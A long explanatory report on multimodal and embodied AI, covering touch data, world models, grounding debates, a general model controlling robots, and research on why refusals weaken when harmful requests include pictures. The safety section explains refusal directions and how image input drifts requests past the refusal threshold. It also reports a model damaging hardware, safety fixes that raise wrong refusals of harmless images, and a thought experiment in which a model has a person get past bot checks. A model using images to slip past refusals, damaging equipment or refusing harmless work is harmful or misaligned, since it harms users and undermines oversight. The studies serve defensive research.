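### Small tests and home-made rivals

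Most of these results rest on 20 trials per task. If a robot succeeds in 14 of 20, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. Averages over several tasks are more reliable, but a difference of one to three trials on a single task could easily be due to chance.

The teams also usually train the rival systems themselves, and methods tend to do worse when other teams rebuild them. In the TacVLA team's tests, the contact gate raised success by 12.5 points. When Tao and colleagues rebuilt that approach for their own robot, it scored 72.5%, less than 4 points above their model with plain touch input. Parés-Morlans and colleagues rebuilt ForceVLA and TA-VLA, which on average performed about the same as π0.5 without force. Differences in sensors and tasks may explain some of this, as may the care each team puts into its own system.

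### The shortage of touch data

Developers can collect pictures and text from the web, but touch recordings have to come from robots or people wearing sensors. Most of the experiments above used 50 to 100 demonstrations per task, and several teams trained a separate model for each task. These results are therefore weak evidence of whether a model could apply what it learned from touch to a new task.

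Recordings from different sensors are also hard to combine. TacVLA's array produces 120 pressure readings, ForeTac-VLA's produces 28 per finger, and VT-WAM's sensors produce a grid of 35 × 20 points that each move in three dimensions. Yang and colleagues found that even replacing a worn pad with another of the same type can shift the readings.

Larger collections of robot data seem to help. On eight simulated tasks with 100 trials each, a model called N0-TWAM scored 84.5% after pretraining on more than 30,000 hours of robot data, most of it with touch, and 65.4% after pretraining on a fifth of that data. VTAM scored 83.4% without any pretraining on touch. It started from a model trained on ordinary video and learned touch from the task demonstrations, which suggests that knowledge of how things move and deform on camera can partly make up for missing touch data. Its touch encoder also worked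 on a second brand of sensor without retraining, but both brands are camera-based, and the team still needed 100 new demonstrations for the robot with the second sensor.

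## Does fuller integration need a body, or is feedback from a world enough?

Some researchers think AI models will connect their modalities properly only if they learn by acting and observing the results. A person who pushes a plug into a socket to record touch data can learn this way, by pushing differently and noticing what changes, while a camera at the side can only record what the person does. These researchers disagree about whether the learner needs a body or whether a simulation or a computer screen would be enough.

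### What acting adds to watching

Suppose the air pressure is low on one day in five. A storm follows on 80% of those days and on 5% of the others, so the base rate, the chance of a storm on any day, is 20%. Someone who only watches a barometer learns, correctly, that a low reading goes with an 80% chance of a storm. If the same person pushes the needle down by hand, the chance stays at 20%. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, "do" marks a value that someone has set instead of observed:

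$$P(\text{storm}\mid\text{low})=0.8,\qquad P(\text{storm}\mid do(\text{low}))=0.2\times0.8+0.8\times0.05=0.2$$

Barometer readings alone can't show whether the needle's movements cause storms or low pressure causes both, but moving the needle at random for a few weeks and recording the weather would show which is true.

Watching can be enough if the watcher knows what caused a change. Someone who sees a person push a barometer's needle down, and then sees fine weather, learns as much as the person who pushed it. A reader can also learn the result from a book. An agent that acts has the advantage of knowing which changes it made and being able to choose the trial that would answer its question.

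Recordings of other people's actions are riskier to learn from when they leave out the reasons for those actions. Suppose an operator feels a plug catch and pushes harder. The camera records the push but not the feeling, so a model may learn that hard pushes make plugs catch. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, warns that a probability learned from observations doesn't automatically predict the result of an intervention. The recordings would be safer if they included everything the operator responded to, which here means touch or force.

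### Predicting the result of an action

A world model predicts what happens next, often given an action. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, give a definition whose core is

$$p_\theta(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),\qquad s_t\sim q_\theta(s_t\mid o_{\le t},a_{<t})$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $a_t$ the action and $\theta$ the model's weights. An agent rarely observes the whole state, so the second part estimates it from the agent's observations $o$ and its earlier actions. This estimate is a natural place to join modalities, because sight, sound and touch can all update it.

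A model trained on video without actions learns an average over whatever people in the videos tend to do:

$$p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t)=\sum_{a}p(a\mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a)$$

Suppose a video model learns from videos of people moving a cup that stands at the edge of a table. They pull it back 99% of the time and push it outwards 1% of the time. If a push makes it fall in 95% of cases and a pull never does, the model predicts about a 1% chance of a fall. That is right for a typical video, but if a robot is about to push the cup, the chance is 95%.

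An agent with an action-conditioned model can correct it in a loop:

1. The robot predicts the results of several possible pushes. Its model expects a cup to slide 1 cm per unit of push, so it chooses 10 units to move the cup 10 cm.
2. It pushes, and the cup slides 6 cm.
3. It compares the result with the prediction and finds that the cup slid 0.6 cm per unit.
4. It updates the model. A single measurement may be off, so it moves its estimate only halfway, to 0.8. For the remaining 4 cm it chooses 5 units, the cup slides 3 cm, and the estimate falls to 0.7.

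The comparison reveals an error but not always its cause. In an example from *Physical AI*, a robot lifts an object and the camera image does not match the torque in its joints. The object may be heavier than expected, the grip may have failed, or a sensor may be faulty.

Feedback matters more as plans get longer. If each predicted step has a 98% chance of being right and one mistake ruins the plan, a plan of 50 steps succeeds 36% of the time. A robot that looks again after every few steps can catch a mistake before it ruins the plan.

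### How much does feedback help?

The cleanest test of whether acting matters is to give two learners the same experience but let only one of them act. Richard Held and Alan Hein did this with pairs of kittens in 1963. One kitten in each pair walked around a drum, and its movements carried the other around in a basket. Both kittens saw much the same things, but only the ones that walked learned to guide their paws by sight normally.

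Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney ran a similar experiment in 2021 with networks learning Atari games. One network played, and a second trained on the same play without choosing any moves. The second usually played far worse, because it never saw the results of its own mistakes. Letting it learn from even a modest share of its own play closed much of the gap. Neither network had a body, so in this case feedback on its own choices was enough to improve the second network's learning.

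Robots benefit from practice as well. In 2024, researchers at Berkeley published HIL-SERL, a method in which a real robot arm learns by trial and error while a person steps in to correct it. After 1 to 2.5 hours of practice per task, the arm succeeded almost every time, about twice as often on average as policies that had only imitated people. In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence applied the idea to a large VLA, π*0.6. Learning from its own attempts and from human corrections more than doubled the model's hourly completions on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved its failures. Part of the gain in both projects may come from the corrections, since they give the robot good demonstrations where it needs them.

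Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, learned to control a robot arm from recordings alone. Its developers first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to predict the missing parts of a clip, as vectors instead of pixels. They then froze the network and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings to predict how the vectors change when the arm moves. The system plans by simulating many movements and choosing the one whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. In two laboratories that had supplied no training data, it picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 65%, though there were few trials and the team had to search for a camera position that worked. V-JEPA 2 takes in a new camera image after each movement but doesn't learn from its failures, so these results show the value of training on recorded actions more than the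 value of practice.

Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap presented in September 2025, learned a world model of the game Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded play. An agent then practised inside that model without playing the real game. When tested in the real game, the agent found diamonds, though in only 0.7% of attempts. The model predicted the effects of actions nearly as well when it had the players' key presses for only 100 of the recorded hours as when it had them for all 2,500. A world model may therefore be able to learn most of what it needs from video, with much less action data to connect it to the controls.

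By 2026, many robot models combined prediction with action. *Physical AI* describes DreamZero, which generates future video and movements together, and InternVLA-A1.5, which learns from a video model during training but runs without it. Such models are not yet clearly ahead. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the September standings on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark with 42 tasks for a two-armed robot. InternVLA-A1.5 succeeded 7.1% of the time and OpenWAM-α, which also predicts future observations, 11.9%. The VLA π0.5 scored 6.9%, and the leading trained policy, DM0.5, 19.3%. These models also differ in their training data, so the standings can't isolate the effect of prediction.

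Most of these experiments measure how often a task succeeds. A robot that practises a grasp for two hours may learn that grasp well without getting better at connecting words, sights and forces in general.

### What connects a symbol to a thing?

The philosophical debate about bodies started with language. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated the symbol grounding problem with a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols. Harnad argued that some symbols must connect directly to the ability to pick out things through the senses, and that others can then build on them. For example, a person who can recognise horses and stripes can recognise a zebra from the description "a horse with stripes".

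Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning, which they define as the link between words and what a speaker intends by them. In their thought experiment, a clever octopus taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages between two people on separate islands. When one of them asks how to make a weapon out of sticks to fight off an attacking bear, the octopus doesn't know what sticks are.

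Language models now give sensible answers to requests of this kind, although their training text contains many descriptions of sticks and bears. These answers weaken any prediction that a system without meaning, as Bender and Koller define it, will be useless in a new situation. They don't refute the argument, because that definition requires more than good answers. The argument also doesn't apply directly to models trained on pictures and sound. CLIP can pick out a zebra in a photograph, which is part of what Harnad asked for, though it learned this from captions.

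Bisk and colleagues, also in 2020, described five "world scopes" from which a system could learn language: a fixed collection of text, the text of the internet, perception, embodiment and social interaction. They expected each to add something the earlier ones lacked. Omni models have reached the third scope, and systems trained on robot data or in simulators have reached the fourth. The scopes put sources of data in order but don't provide a test of whether a model has learned what each source offers. For example, an omni model that guesses the sound from the picture has perceptual data but uses it poorly.

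### Does joining modalities sever them?

Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, argues in *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025) that the usual way of building multimodal models damages the abilities it is supposed to connect. People use overlapping abilities to read, see, speak and move, but developers split these activities into separate streams, train a module for each, and then join the modules in one internal space.

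Spiegel objects that one picture can have many correct captions, and one instruction many correct movements, so training that pulls matching pairs towards a single point oversimplifies the connection. He argues that a shared space doesn't solve this, because a vector's meaning depends on how the parts that produce text, images or movements use it. If each part has its own training goal, the same vector can have a different meaning in each. He also objects that models learn from concepts people have already formed, not from the process of forming them. He would put text, images and video through one perception system and produce text, movement and navigation with one action system. The agent would then learn by interacting, and specialised processing would emerge where it was useful.

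Some of the evidence fits this view. When unified models learned to call a microwave oven a rice cooker, the images they drew hardly changed, as we would expect if each output gives the shared vectors its own meaning. Gemma 4 12B also developed something like an encoder in its early layers, though nobody designed one.

Other evidence counts against Spiegel. Early and late fusion reached about the same loss when Shukor and colleagues trained both from scratch. Light training on a model's own answers closed the performance gap between typed and printed questions, which should not be so easy if the connection between modalities were severed. Gemma's specialised layers also emerged without any interaction with a world. Spiegel suggests that models are bad at counting letters partly because they can't see what they write, but most of the models in the REST test did worse when they had to read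 a question from an image.

His proposal remains untested. A test would need two models with the same architecture and the same observations, only one of which chose its actions. Researchers would then test both models for consistency and transfer between modalities. The Atari experiment had this design, but with a single modality.

### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, distinguish grounding from embodiment, which the earlier debate often conflated. Grounding ties symbols to something outside them that follows consistent rules, while embodiment means being present in physical space. Ma and Narayanan define intelligence as motivation, prediction, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience, and argue that none of these needs a body. Prediction doesn't even need grounding, since language models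 learn to predict text from text alone. The other three need a world that responds, but that world can be digital.

Their example is a language model that has a memory and can write its own tools. A person asks it to earn a certain sum online. It could sell code or data processing, see which work pays best and do more of that. A human helper would transfer money and get past checks for bots, but only on the model's instructions.

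Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that their conclusion depends heavily on the definitions, and they report no experiment. They concede that physical intuition may require a body, but argue that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition. That may hold for intelligence in general, but it doesn't show whether a model without a body can connect sight with touch and force, because physical intuition is part of that ability. They expect AI to arise first through embodiment, since a simulated world as rich and consistent as the real one would be hard to build.

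David Silver and Richard Sutton took a similar position in their 2025 essay on the "era of experience". They expect agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own actions and observations, with rewards from the world, such as a heart rate or an exam result, instead of from a person's opinion of an answer. Much of this learning needs no robot. AlphaProof, one of their examples, started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. However, many everyday actions don't produce feedback as exact as that of formal mathematics.

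Newer models have done well in on-screen worlds. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* covers OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, which scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Another test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model in an unfamiliar game without instructions, and the model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. People solve nearly all of these games. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next. Feedback from a digital world can therefore be enough for a model to work out new rules, at least in small, closed worlds.

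### A general model takes over a robot

If physical skill required a body, a general model should be bad at controlling a robot it was never trained on. Until recently, general models were. In a 2025 test that Jacobs describes in *LLMs tried to run a robot in the real world*, the best model completed 40% of its tasks with a robot vacuum cleaner, compared with 95% for people, even though it used only simple commands such as "move forward" and "rotate".

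Zhang and colleagues gave Astra a harder job. On each turn it received three camera images and the positions of both arms, then chose where the grippers should go next. Ordinary software worked out the joint movements. There was no trained robot policy, no depth reading and no ready-made command for picking things up. Over 2,100 simulated trials on RoboDojo, Astra succeeded 22.5% of the time, more than any of the 40 trained policies. These are the success rates in percent by type of task:

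| Type of task | Astra | DM0.5 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 30.5 | 11.0 | 8.2 |
| Precision | 4.0 | 16.8 | 5.5 |
| Long tasks | 8.3 | 19.5 | 14.7 |
| Memory | 38.7 | 47.4 | 4.6 |
| Open-ended | 31.0 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Average | 22.5 | 19.3 | 6.9 |

Astra arranged number tiles into the largest possible number in 60% of trials, while no trained policy exceeded 5%, but it never succeeded in inserting tubes into a rack. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* points out that Astra's lead depends on the mix of tasks. Without the open-ended tasks, DM0.5 would be ahead by 23.7% to 20.4%. Astra also received written descriptions of the tasks and how they were scored, which the trained policies did not. GPT-5.5 had the same descriptions and controls and scored 0.9%, so these alone don't explain Astra's result.

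Other evaluations also found this unevenness. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports that Astra did well on several benchmarks without training for them but fell far behind trained policies on a set of humanoid household tasks. The results fit the account in *Embodied AI* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), in which multimodal language models reason well about a task but neglect physical constraints, while world models predict physical effects but are weak on open-ended meaning.

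This is evidence against the claim that a model needs its own body to learn to guide one. It's weaker evidence that no robot data are necessary. None of these teams trained Astra for their tests, but OpenAI may have trained it on robot recordings or simulations. People with bodies also produced the text and pictures Astra learned from.

### Does Astra use the feedback?

Zhang and colleagues took eight pick-up tasks that Astra could solve and interfered with its senses or movements. Astra still solved all eight with the pictures upside down, six with left and right mirrored, four with the direction of the movement axes reversed, and three with a random error averaging 10 cm added to every movement. During one success with reversed axes, it wrote that its estimate of forward and back had been the wrong way round.

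That is a correction of perception through action, the hardest of the five abilities to find in most multimodal models. The evidence is still limited because Astra attempted each task only once per condition. It had already solved these eight tasks once, but might have failed some of them on a second attempt even without interference. Any success could also come from repeated tries, and the correction does not last beyond the episode.

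Astra did much better in simulation when it had more chances to correct itself. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), researchers first let Astra study each benchmark's demonstrations and write itself notes and code. They then gave it ten times the usual number of steps, which roughly tripled Astra's success on RoboDojo, to 81.9%. Demonstrations don't always help, though. When Zhang and colleagues gave Astra just one, from a different arrangement of the same task, its success fell from 22.9% to 17.9%.

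Astra also misreads the results of its actions. In one task, it concluded that a mug was hanging on a peg because the handle and the peg overlapped in the camera image. The handle was not around the peg, and the mug ended up on the table. Tugging the mug gently would have been a better check than looking again.

The same team tested ways to combine Astra with π0.5. When Astra set the subgoals and π0.5 carried them out unsupervised, the success rate was 5.8%, slightly below that of π0.5 alone. When Astra reviewed each proposed movement and could change it, the success rate rose to 23.6%. Reviewing four movements at a time raised it to 25.8% and used about a third of the computation.

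*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), from the robot company Galbot, reports similar gains on ten RoboDojo tasks. Astra succeeded in 13 of 50 trials alone and in 24 when combined with a trained policy, although it produced or corrected only 14% of the combined system's movement steps. On ten simpler tasks from another benchmark, Astra did slightly better alone, with 49 successes out of 50, compared with 46 for the combination. The trained policy helped on tasks that required practised movements but slightly reduced success on tasks where Astra could already plan the movements.

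### Contact on real robots

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also covers eight real robots, which Astra controlled without demonstrations. Astra moved rigid objects successfully in 17 of 18 trials. It folded cloth in 2 of 4 trials on one arm and failed to insert a plug in all 11 trials on three robots.

Astra did find ways to get a better view. While it held a flower above a vase with one arm, the stem's position kept the opening out of view of that arm's camera, so Astra moved its other arm until the camera on that one had a clear view. Zhang and colleagues saw the same behaviour in simulation, but they had advised it in their instructions.

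Astra's plug failures might come from a lack of bodily experience, but they might also come from a missing sensor, since people with numb fingers would have trouble with a plug too. Trained policies that rely on cameras also struggle with plugs, and finer training or force readings improved their performance. Giving Astra a force reading in each observation would help separate the two explanations.

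Newer models have improved but still struggle to grasp objects. In a November 2026 benchmark, language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, compared with 46.1 for the original Astra. Each model had five practice runs per task and could save what it learned. None of the nine models got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they placed five dishes in 90 dishwasher trials. Whenever a model succeeded in putting a box on a shelf, it did so by having the robot press the box between its palms.

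### What learning by acting requires

The first requirement is data that record actions. V-JEPA 2 and Dreamer 4 suggest that plain video can supply most of the material, but successful demonstrations on a real robot are expensive and often don't exist for new tasks. A robot's own attempts could help fill this gap. *VICTR* (2026) suggests that a model like Astra would get more useful context from its earlier attempts in the same place, marked as successes or failures, than from other demonstrations. *Physical AI* adds that a failed attempt can teach a model how objects behave even though the model shouldn't imitate it.

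The model also has to keep up with the world, unless the world can wait. In Galbot's walking tests, a 30-second run required 250 calls to Astra of about 40 seconds each, or about 2 hours and 46 minutes of thinking, while the simulator was paused. A real humanoid can't pause mid-step. On one real humanoid, Astra spent about 90% of each run thinking and needed over an hour for a single manipulation trial. A small, fast controller on the robot can keep it upright in the meantime, but it can't detect when the plan is out of date. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* cites Princeton researcher Zeyu Shen, who doubts that such models will take over robotics, because they react too slowly to sudden changes.

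Memory matters both within a task and between tasks. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores show how much Astra gained from keeping its earlier reasoning. In household simulations, it sometimes forgot the side effects of its own actions, such as leaving a refrigerator open. In most of these tests, Astra started each episode with no memory of the last one. An agent of the kind Silver and Sutton describe would have to carry its experience forward for months.

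Learning by trial and error also needs a world where mistakes don't do lasting damage. A simulator can restore a broken egg. On real robots, finger motors stalled, and an overheated torso ended both attempts at one task. Zhang and colleagues stopped their hardware tests after Astra's movements damaged equipment. Even in simulation, extra steps don't help after an irreversible mistake. When Astra knocked over a cup and spilled the liquid, it stood the cup up again and went on pouring, but it could no longer complete the task.

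Cost may be the easiest of these to reduce. The best combination of Astra, demonstrations and π0.5 used about 19 million tokens per task on RoboDojo, or roughly $19 by the research team's rule of thumb. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which the testing group Robocurve had real robot arms stand three bottles upright. The original control software required a new answer from Astra for nearly every movement. The group then let the same model adjust its speed and send several commands at once. Successes rose from 5 to 10 out of 10, the median time fell from 16.6 to 4 minutes, and the average cost per attempt fell from $164 to $13.

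## How does loose integration affect safety, and what would closer integration change?

A general model used to control a robot keeps the safety training it received as a chatbot, most of which used text. Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests mainly with written examples, because harmful images, recordings and videos are harder to collect. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) notes that multimodal models usually inherit their refusals from their language-model backbone, with little further training.

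Refusals inherited from text training can fail in several ways when a request includes a picture. The model may not recognise what the picture shows. It may recognise the content but represent it in a way that the text examples used to teach refusal didn't cover. Training on images may also have weakened the refusals, in which case the model would answer more harmful text-only requests as well.

### The same request with and without a picture

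Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMAligner*, gave models 972 harmful requests, once as text alone and once as text with a picture. These are the percentages that each model refused:

| Model | Text only | With a picture | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41.6 | 0.6 | 40.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.4 | 4.0 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.0 | 49.8 | 32.2 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.2 | 49.3 | 27.0 |
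| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0 | 57.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.0 | 46.9 | 22.1 |

The average refusal rate of the first four models, which are open, fell by more than half, from 57.5% to 25.9% (31.61 percentage points). The rates of the two closed models fell somewhat less. People can exploit such differences.

To check whether the open models had understood the requests, the team had GPT-5.4-mini read the answers the models gave instead of refusing. On average, 92% of these answers dealt with the harmful request at least in part, and 61% dealt with it fully. Only 7% were off topic, so failure to recognise the content explains little of the fall in refusals. In a second check, two AI judges found that nearly all the pairs expressed the same intent, but this evidence is weaker because the judges were given only the words of each request, without the picture.

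The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. MMAligner reports a later experiment in which an unmodified LLaVA-1.5 refused 196 (25.4%) of 772 of the same requests with pictures, whereas the first result implies only six refusals among all 972. Across the four open models, the later refusal rates average 38.1%, which would reduce the fall to about 19 points if the text scores stayed the same. Refusals are hard to distinguish from vague answers, and the paper's grading instructions count a reply that only describes the image as a refusal.

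### How researchers compute a refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues traced refusals in language models to a single direction in the models' internal space. To find such a direction, researchers run many typed requests through a model and record its internal vector $h(x)$ at the last token of each request $x$, just before the answer begins. They then subtract the average vector for requests that the model answered, $A$, from the average for those it refused, $R$:

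$$r=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R}h(x)-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x\in A}h(x),\qquad s(x)=\frac{h(x)\cdot r}{\|r\|}$$

The score $s(x)$ measures how far a new request lies along the direction $r$. Suppose the average vector is $(6,1)$ for refused requests and $(2,1)$ for answered ones. Then $r=(4,0)$, and a new request at $(5,3)$ scores 5, closer to the refused average of 6 than to the answered average of 2. The second coordinate does not affect the score.

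What the direction represents depends on which requests are compared. D'Incà and colleagues compared refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones, so their direction may partly represent the difference in subject. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, used only harmful requests, some that the model had refused and some that it had wrongly answered. MMAligner used a related method that finds the main axis of the differences between refused harmful requests and harmless ones.

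A direction that predicts refusals does not necessarily cause them. To test whether it does, MMAligner took 50 harmless requests with pictures and pushed each model's vectors along the direction it had found from text. The models then refused 68% to 92% of the requests. A push of the same length in the opposite direction led to refusals in at most 8% of cases, and a perpendicular push in at most 18%. A direction found from text alone can therefore control refusals of requests with pictures, which counts against the idea that image training had destroyed the refusal mechanism.

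### Why a working mechanism stays inactive

MMAligner also estimated how far a harmless request has to move along the direction before the model refuses it. In Qwen2.5-VL, 92% of harmful text-only requests lay beyond this threshold, but only 43% of harmful requests with pictures did. For Llama 3.2 Vision, the figures were 89% and 52%.

Guo and colleagues examined three open omni models, with sound and video as well as pictures. They paired each typed request with a version of the same request in other modalities and averaged the difference between the two vectors, $g_{\text{raw}}$. From this they removed any part that lay along the refusal direction:

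$$g=g_{\text{raw}}-\frac{g_{\text{raw}}\cdot r}{\|r\|^2}\,r$$

The remainder $g$ is called the modality-induced drift. In the model whose vectors were plotted, images on their own drifted furthest. The further requests drifted, the more the refused and answered ones overlapped along the refusal direction, and the more often the models complied.

D'Incà and colleagues found that images lay well towards refusal in their models, whether they were harmful or not. This seems to contradict the MMAligner result, but both findings can be true. Suppose harmless typed requests score 0, harmful ones 10, harmless pictures 6 and harmful pictures 7, and the model refuses anything above 8. The pictures are closer to refusal than a typical harmless sentence, but the model refuses none of them, and the gap between harmful and harmless is 1 point for pictures instead of 10 for text. All three studies found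 this narrowing of the gap. Their tasks also differed, with D'Incà and colleagues asking for captions of harmful pictures, without a harmful request in words.

Guo and colleagues then subtracted some of the drift while the models ran, and the models complied with fewer harmful requests. Because the drift $g$ is perpendicular to the refusal direction $r$, subtracting it doesn't move a vector towards refusal. The later layers did that once the drift was smaller. The separation seems to matter more here than in CLIP, where closing the gap between images and text had little effect on accuracy. However, the team estimated the drift from harmful requests, so it may include some loss of perceived harm that $r$ doesn't capture.

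### Repairs and wrongly refused requests

Subtracting too much of the drift damages a model's general ability, so Guo and colleagues adjust the amount for each input. Their method, ReGap, first runs the model with a small correction and checks whether the later layers move towards refusal. If they move far enough, it subtracts a larger share of the drift before the model answers, and otherwise a smaller one. These are the percentages of harmful requests that the models complied with, before and after:

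| Form of the request | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Qwen3-Omni 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 82.1 → 17.1 | 86.4 → 30.6 | 83.8 → 48.5 |
| Video | 65.6 → 34.0 | 72.6 → 63.0 | 74.4 → 12.0 |
| Sound | 56.6 → 8.9 | 57.6 → 14.2 | 20.8 → 8.8 |
| Sound and text | 48.8 → 25.8 | 35.2 → 16.6 | 22.4 → 14.1 |
| Omni-modal | 43.0 → 25.8 | 24.0 → 9.1 | 12.6 → 11.8 |

The correction works unevenly on other tests. On MM-SafetyBench, which MMAligner also used, MiniCPM-o's compliance fell only from 69.8% to 65.4%. The models' accuracy on ordinary benchmarks hardly changed, but those benchmarks don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

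D'Incà and colleagues did measure wrong refusals. Their method, MARS, needs no harmful pictures. It estimates what all pictures have in common from randomly coloured images and subtracts that average from the model's vector. If the rest still points towards refusal, MARS pushes it further in that direction. The table gives the percentages of images that the models refused to caption, before and after:

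| Model | Unsafe images | Safe images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 → 43.3 | 0.1 → 1.3 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 → 68.1 | 0.1 → 7.3 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2 → 70.4 | 0.5 → 10.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 → 78.5 | 0.1 → 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 → 51.1 | 0.1 → 0.6 |

Without the subtraction step, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of the safe images. Qwen3.5 had the fewest wrong refusals, but its accuracy on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with pictures, fell from 50.8% to 38.2%.

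When most pictures are harmless, even a modest rate of wrong refusals can mean that most refusals are mistakes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures are unsafe. With MARS, InternVL3.5 would refuse about 70 of those and about 1,020 of the 9,900 safe ones, so 94% of its refusals would be mistakes. Whether a model should refuse to caption every violent picture is also debatable, since a content moderator or a blind user may need the description.

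The MMAligner method changes the model's weights, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests that each exist in both forms. Let $\delta$ be the distance by which a harmful request with a picture lies beyond the refusal threshold. Training reduces a weighted sum of two penalties:

$$\lambda_1\log\!\left(1+e^{-\delta}\right)+\lambda_2\max(0,\delta)^2$$

The first penalty is large when the request falls short of the threshold, and the second grows when it goes too far past it. Further penalties keep the vectors for harmless requests where they were. After this training, the four models refused an average of 99.8% of the held-out harmful requests, and their scores on two general benchmarks fell by less than two points. The average share of harmless requests they refused rose from 0.4% to 1.25%, but the published percentages are consistent with a test of only 60 harmless requests per model, of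 which no model refused more than two.

The same training also raised refusals from 24% to 75% on SaLAD, a benchmark of everyday hazards that was not part of the training. Such a large change from so few examples fits the idea that the models already had most of what they needed. Training on standard refusals, a cruder method, worked about as well against harmful requests, but those models also refused many harmless ones.

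All these repairs need access to a model's internal vectors or weights, and the researchers tested them on open models with at most 30 billion parameters. Closed models show a similar fall in refusals, but outsiders can't check whether it has the same cause.

### What robot safety benchmarks show a model

A robot has to decline harmful requests and also notice hazards that nobody mentions. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, which introduced Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark in 2025, gives everyday examples: a robot shouldn't put a soft toy on a hot stove, serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy or point a knife at a person. There are too many such rules to list, so a robot needs something like common sense.

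Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, describe the second version, ASIMOV-2.0, which has three parts:

- **Injuries in text.** An AI model wrote 319 scenarios based on reports from American emergency departments. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the proposed action is to tell the grandmother at once. The tested model has to name the likely injury and its severity, then judge how the action would change the risk.
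- **Injuries in video.** In 287 generated clips of 5 to 10 seconds, a safe situation becomes unsafe. The model has to identify the risk and the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury.
- **Physical limits.** The model sees one of 164 generated images together with a written limit, such as a robot that can't lift more than 20 kg, and points to the objects it can safely lift. An answer is unsafe if any of its points falls on an object that breaks the limit, according to human raters.

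GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 named the likely injury from text in 92.3% of scenarios on average. The best models were less accurate at judging the effect of an action (74%) and how severe the remaining risk was (66%). Models did worst at staying within physical limits, which even the best model broke in 38.6% of cases and the worst in 75%. They broke them most often when the question concerned the gripper's shape or type.

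The models were also worse at recognising risks in video than in text. The gap was 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1, 40 for GPT-5, and smaller for Gemini. Gemini's estimate of the last moment to intervene was off by an average of 0.75 seconds, long enough for a person walking at normal speed to cover about a metre.

Some of these comparisons may favour Gemini, because Gemini wrote the scenarios and Google's own generators made the videos and images. The text and video scenarios also differ, so the drop between them isn't due to modality alone. The test of physical limits counts only wrong points, so a model that pointed at nothing would get a perfect score. The results date from September 2025, before the current generation of models.

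The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, appeared in July 2026 with Google's robot model Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans a task and hands the movements to a VLA. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that the benchmark tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe calls to the VLA, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure. The announcement gives no scores for the benchmark. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model did better than its predecessor and rival models on two other tests, one of following safety instructions and one of detecting people nearby.

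### Does a model avoid the hazards it can name?

ASIMOV-2.0 can't settle this question because nothing moves in the benchmark, but its results suggest that a model can be good at understanding risks and worse at responding to them. The leading models named injuries well but were much less reliable at judging actions, and they often pointed to objects that broke a limit they had just read. *EmbodiSafety (2026)*, a newer benchmark, tests both how well models understand risks and how they respond to them.

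In a robot with a separate planner, the planner's information about a hazard also has to reach the part that moves the arm. Many VLAs rely more on familiar scenes or remembered positions than on their instructions. If a planner sends such a VLA an instruction to take the spoon instead of the knife, and the knife now lies where the spoon lay in training, the arm may pick up the knife. Reviewing each proposed movement could catch this mistake. When Astra reviewed π0.5's movements on RoboDojo, the pair completed far more tasks than when Astra only set the subgoals, but the experiment measured task success, not safety.

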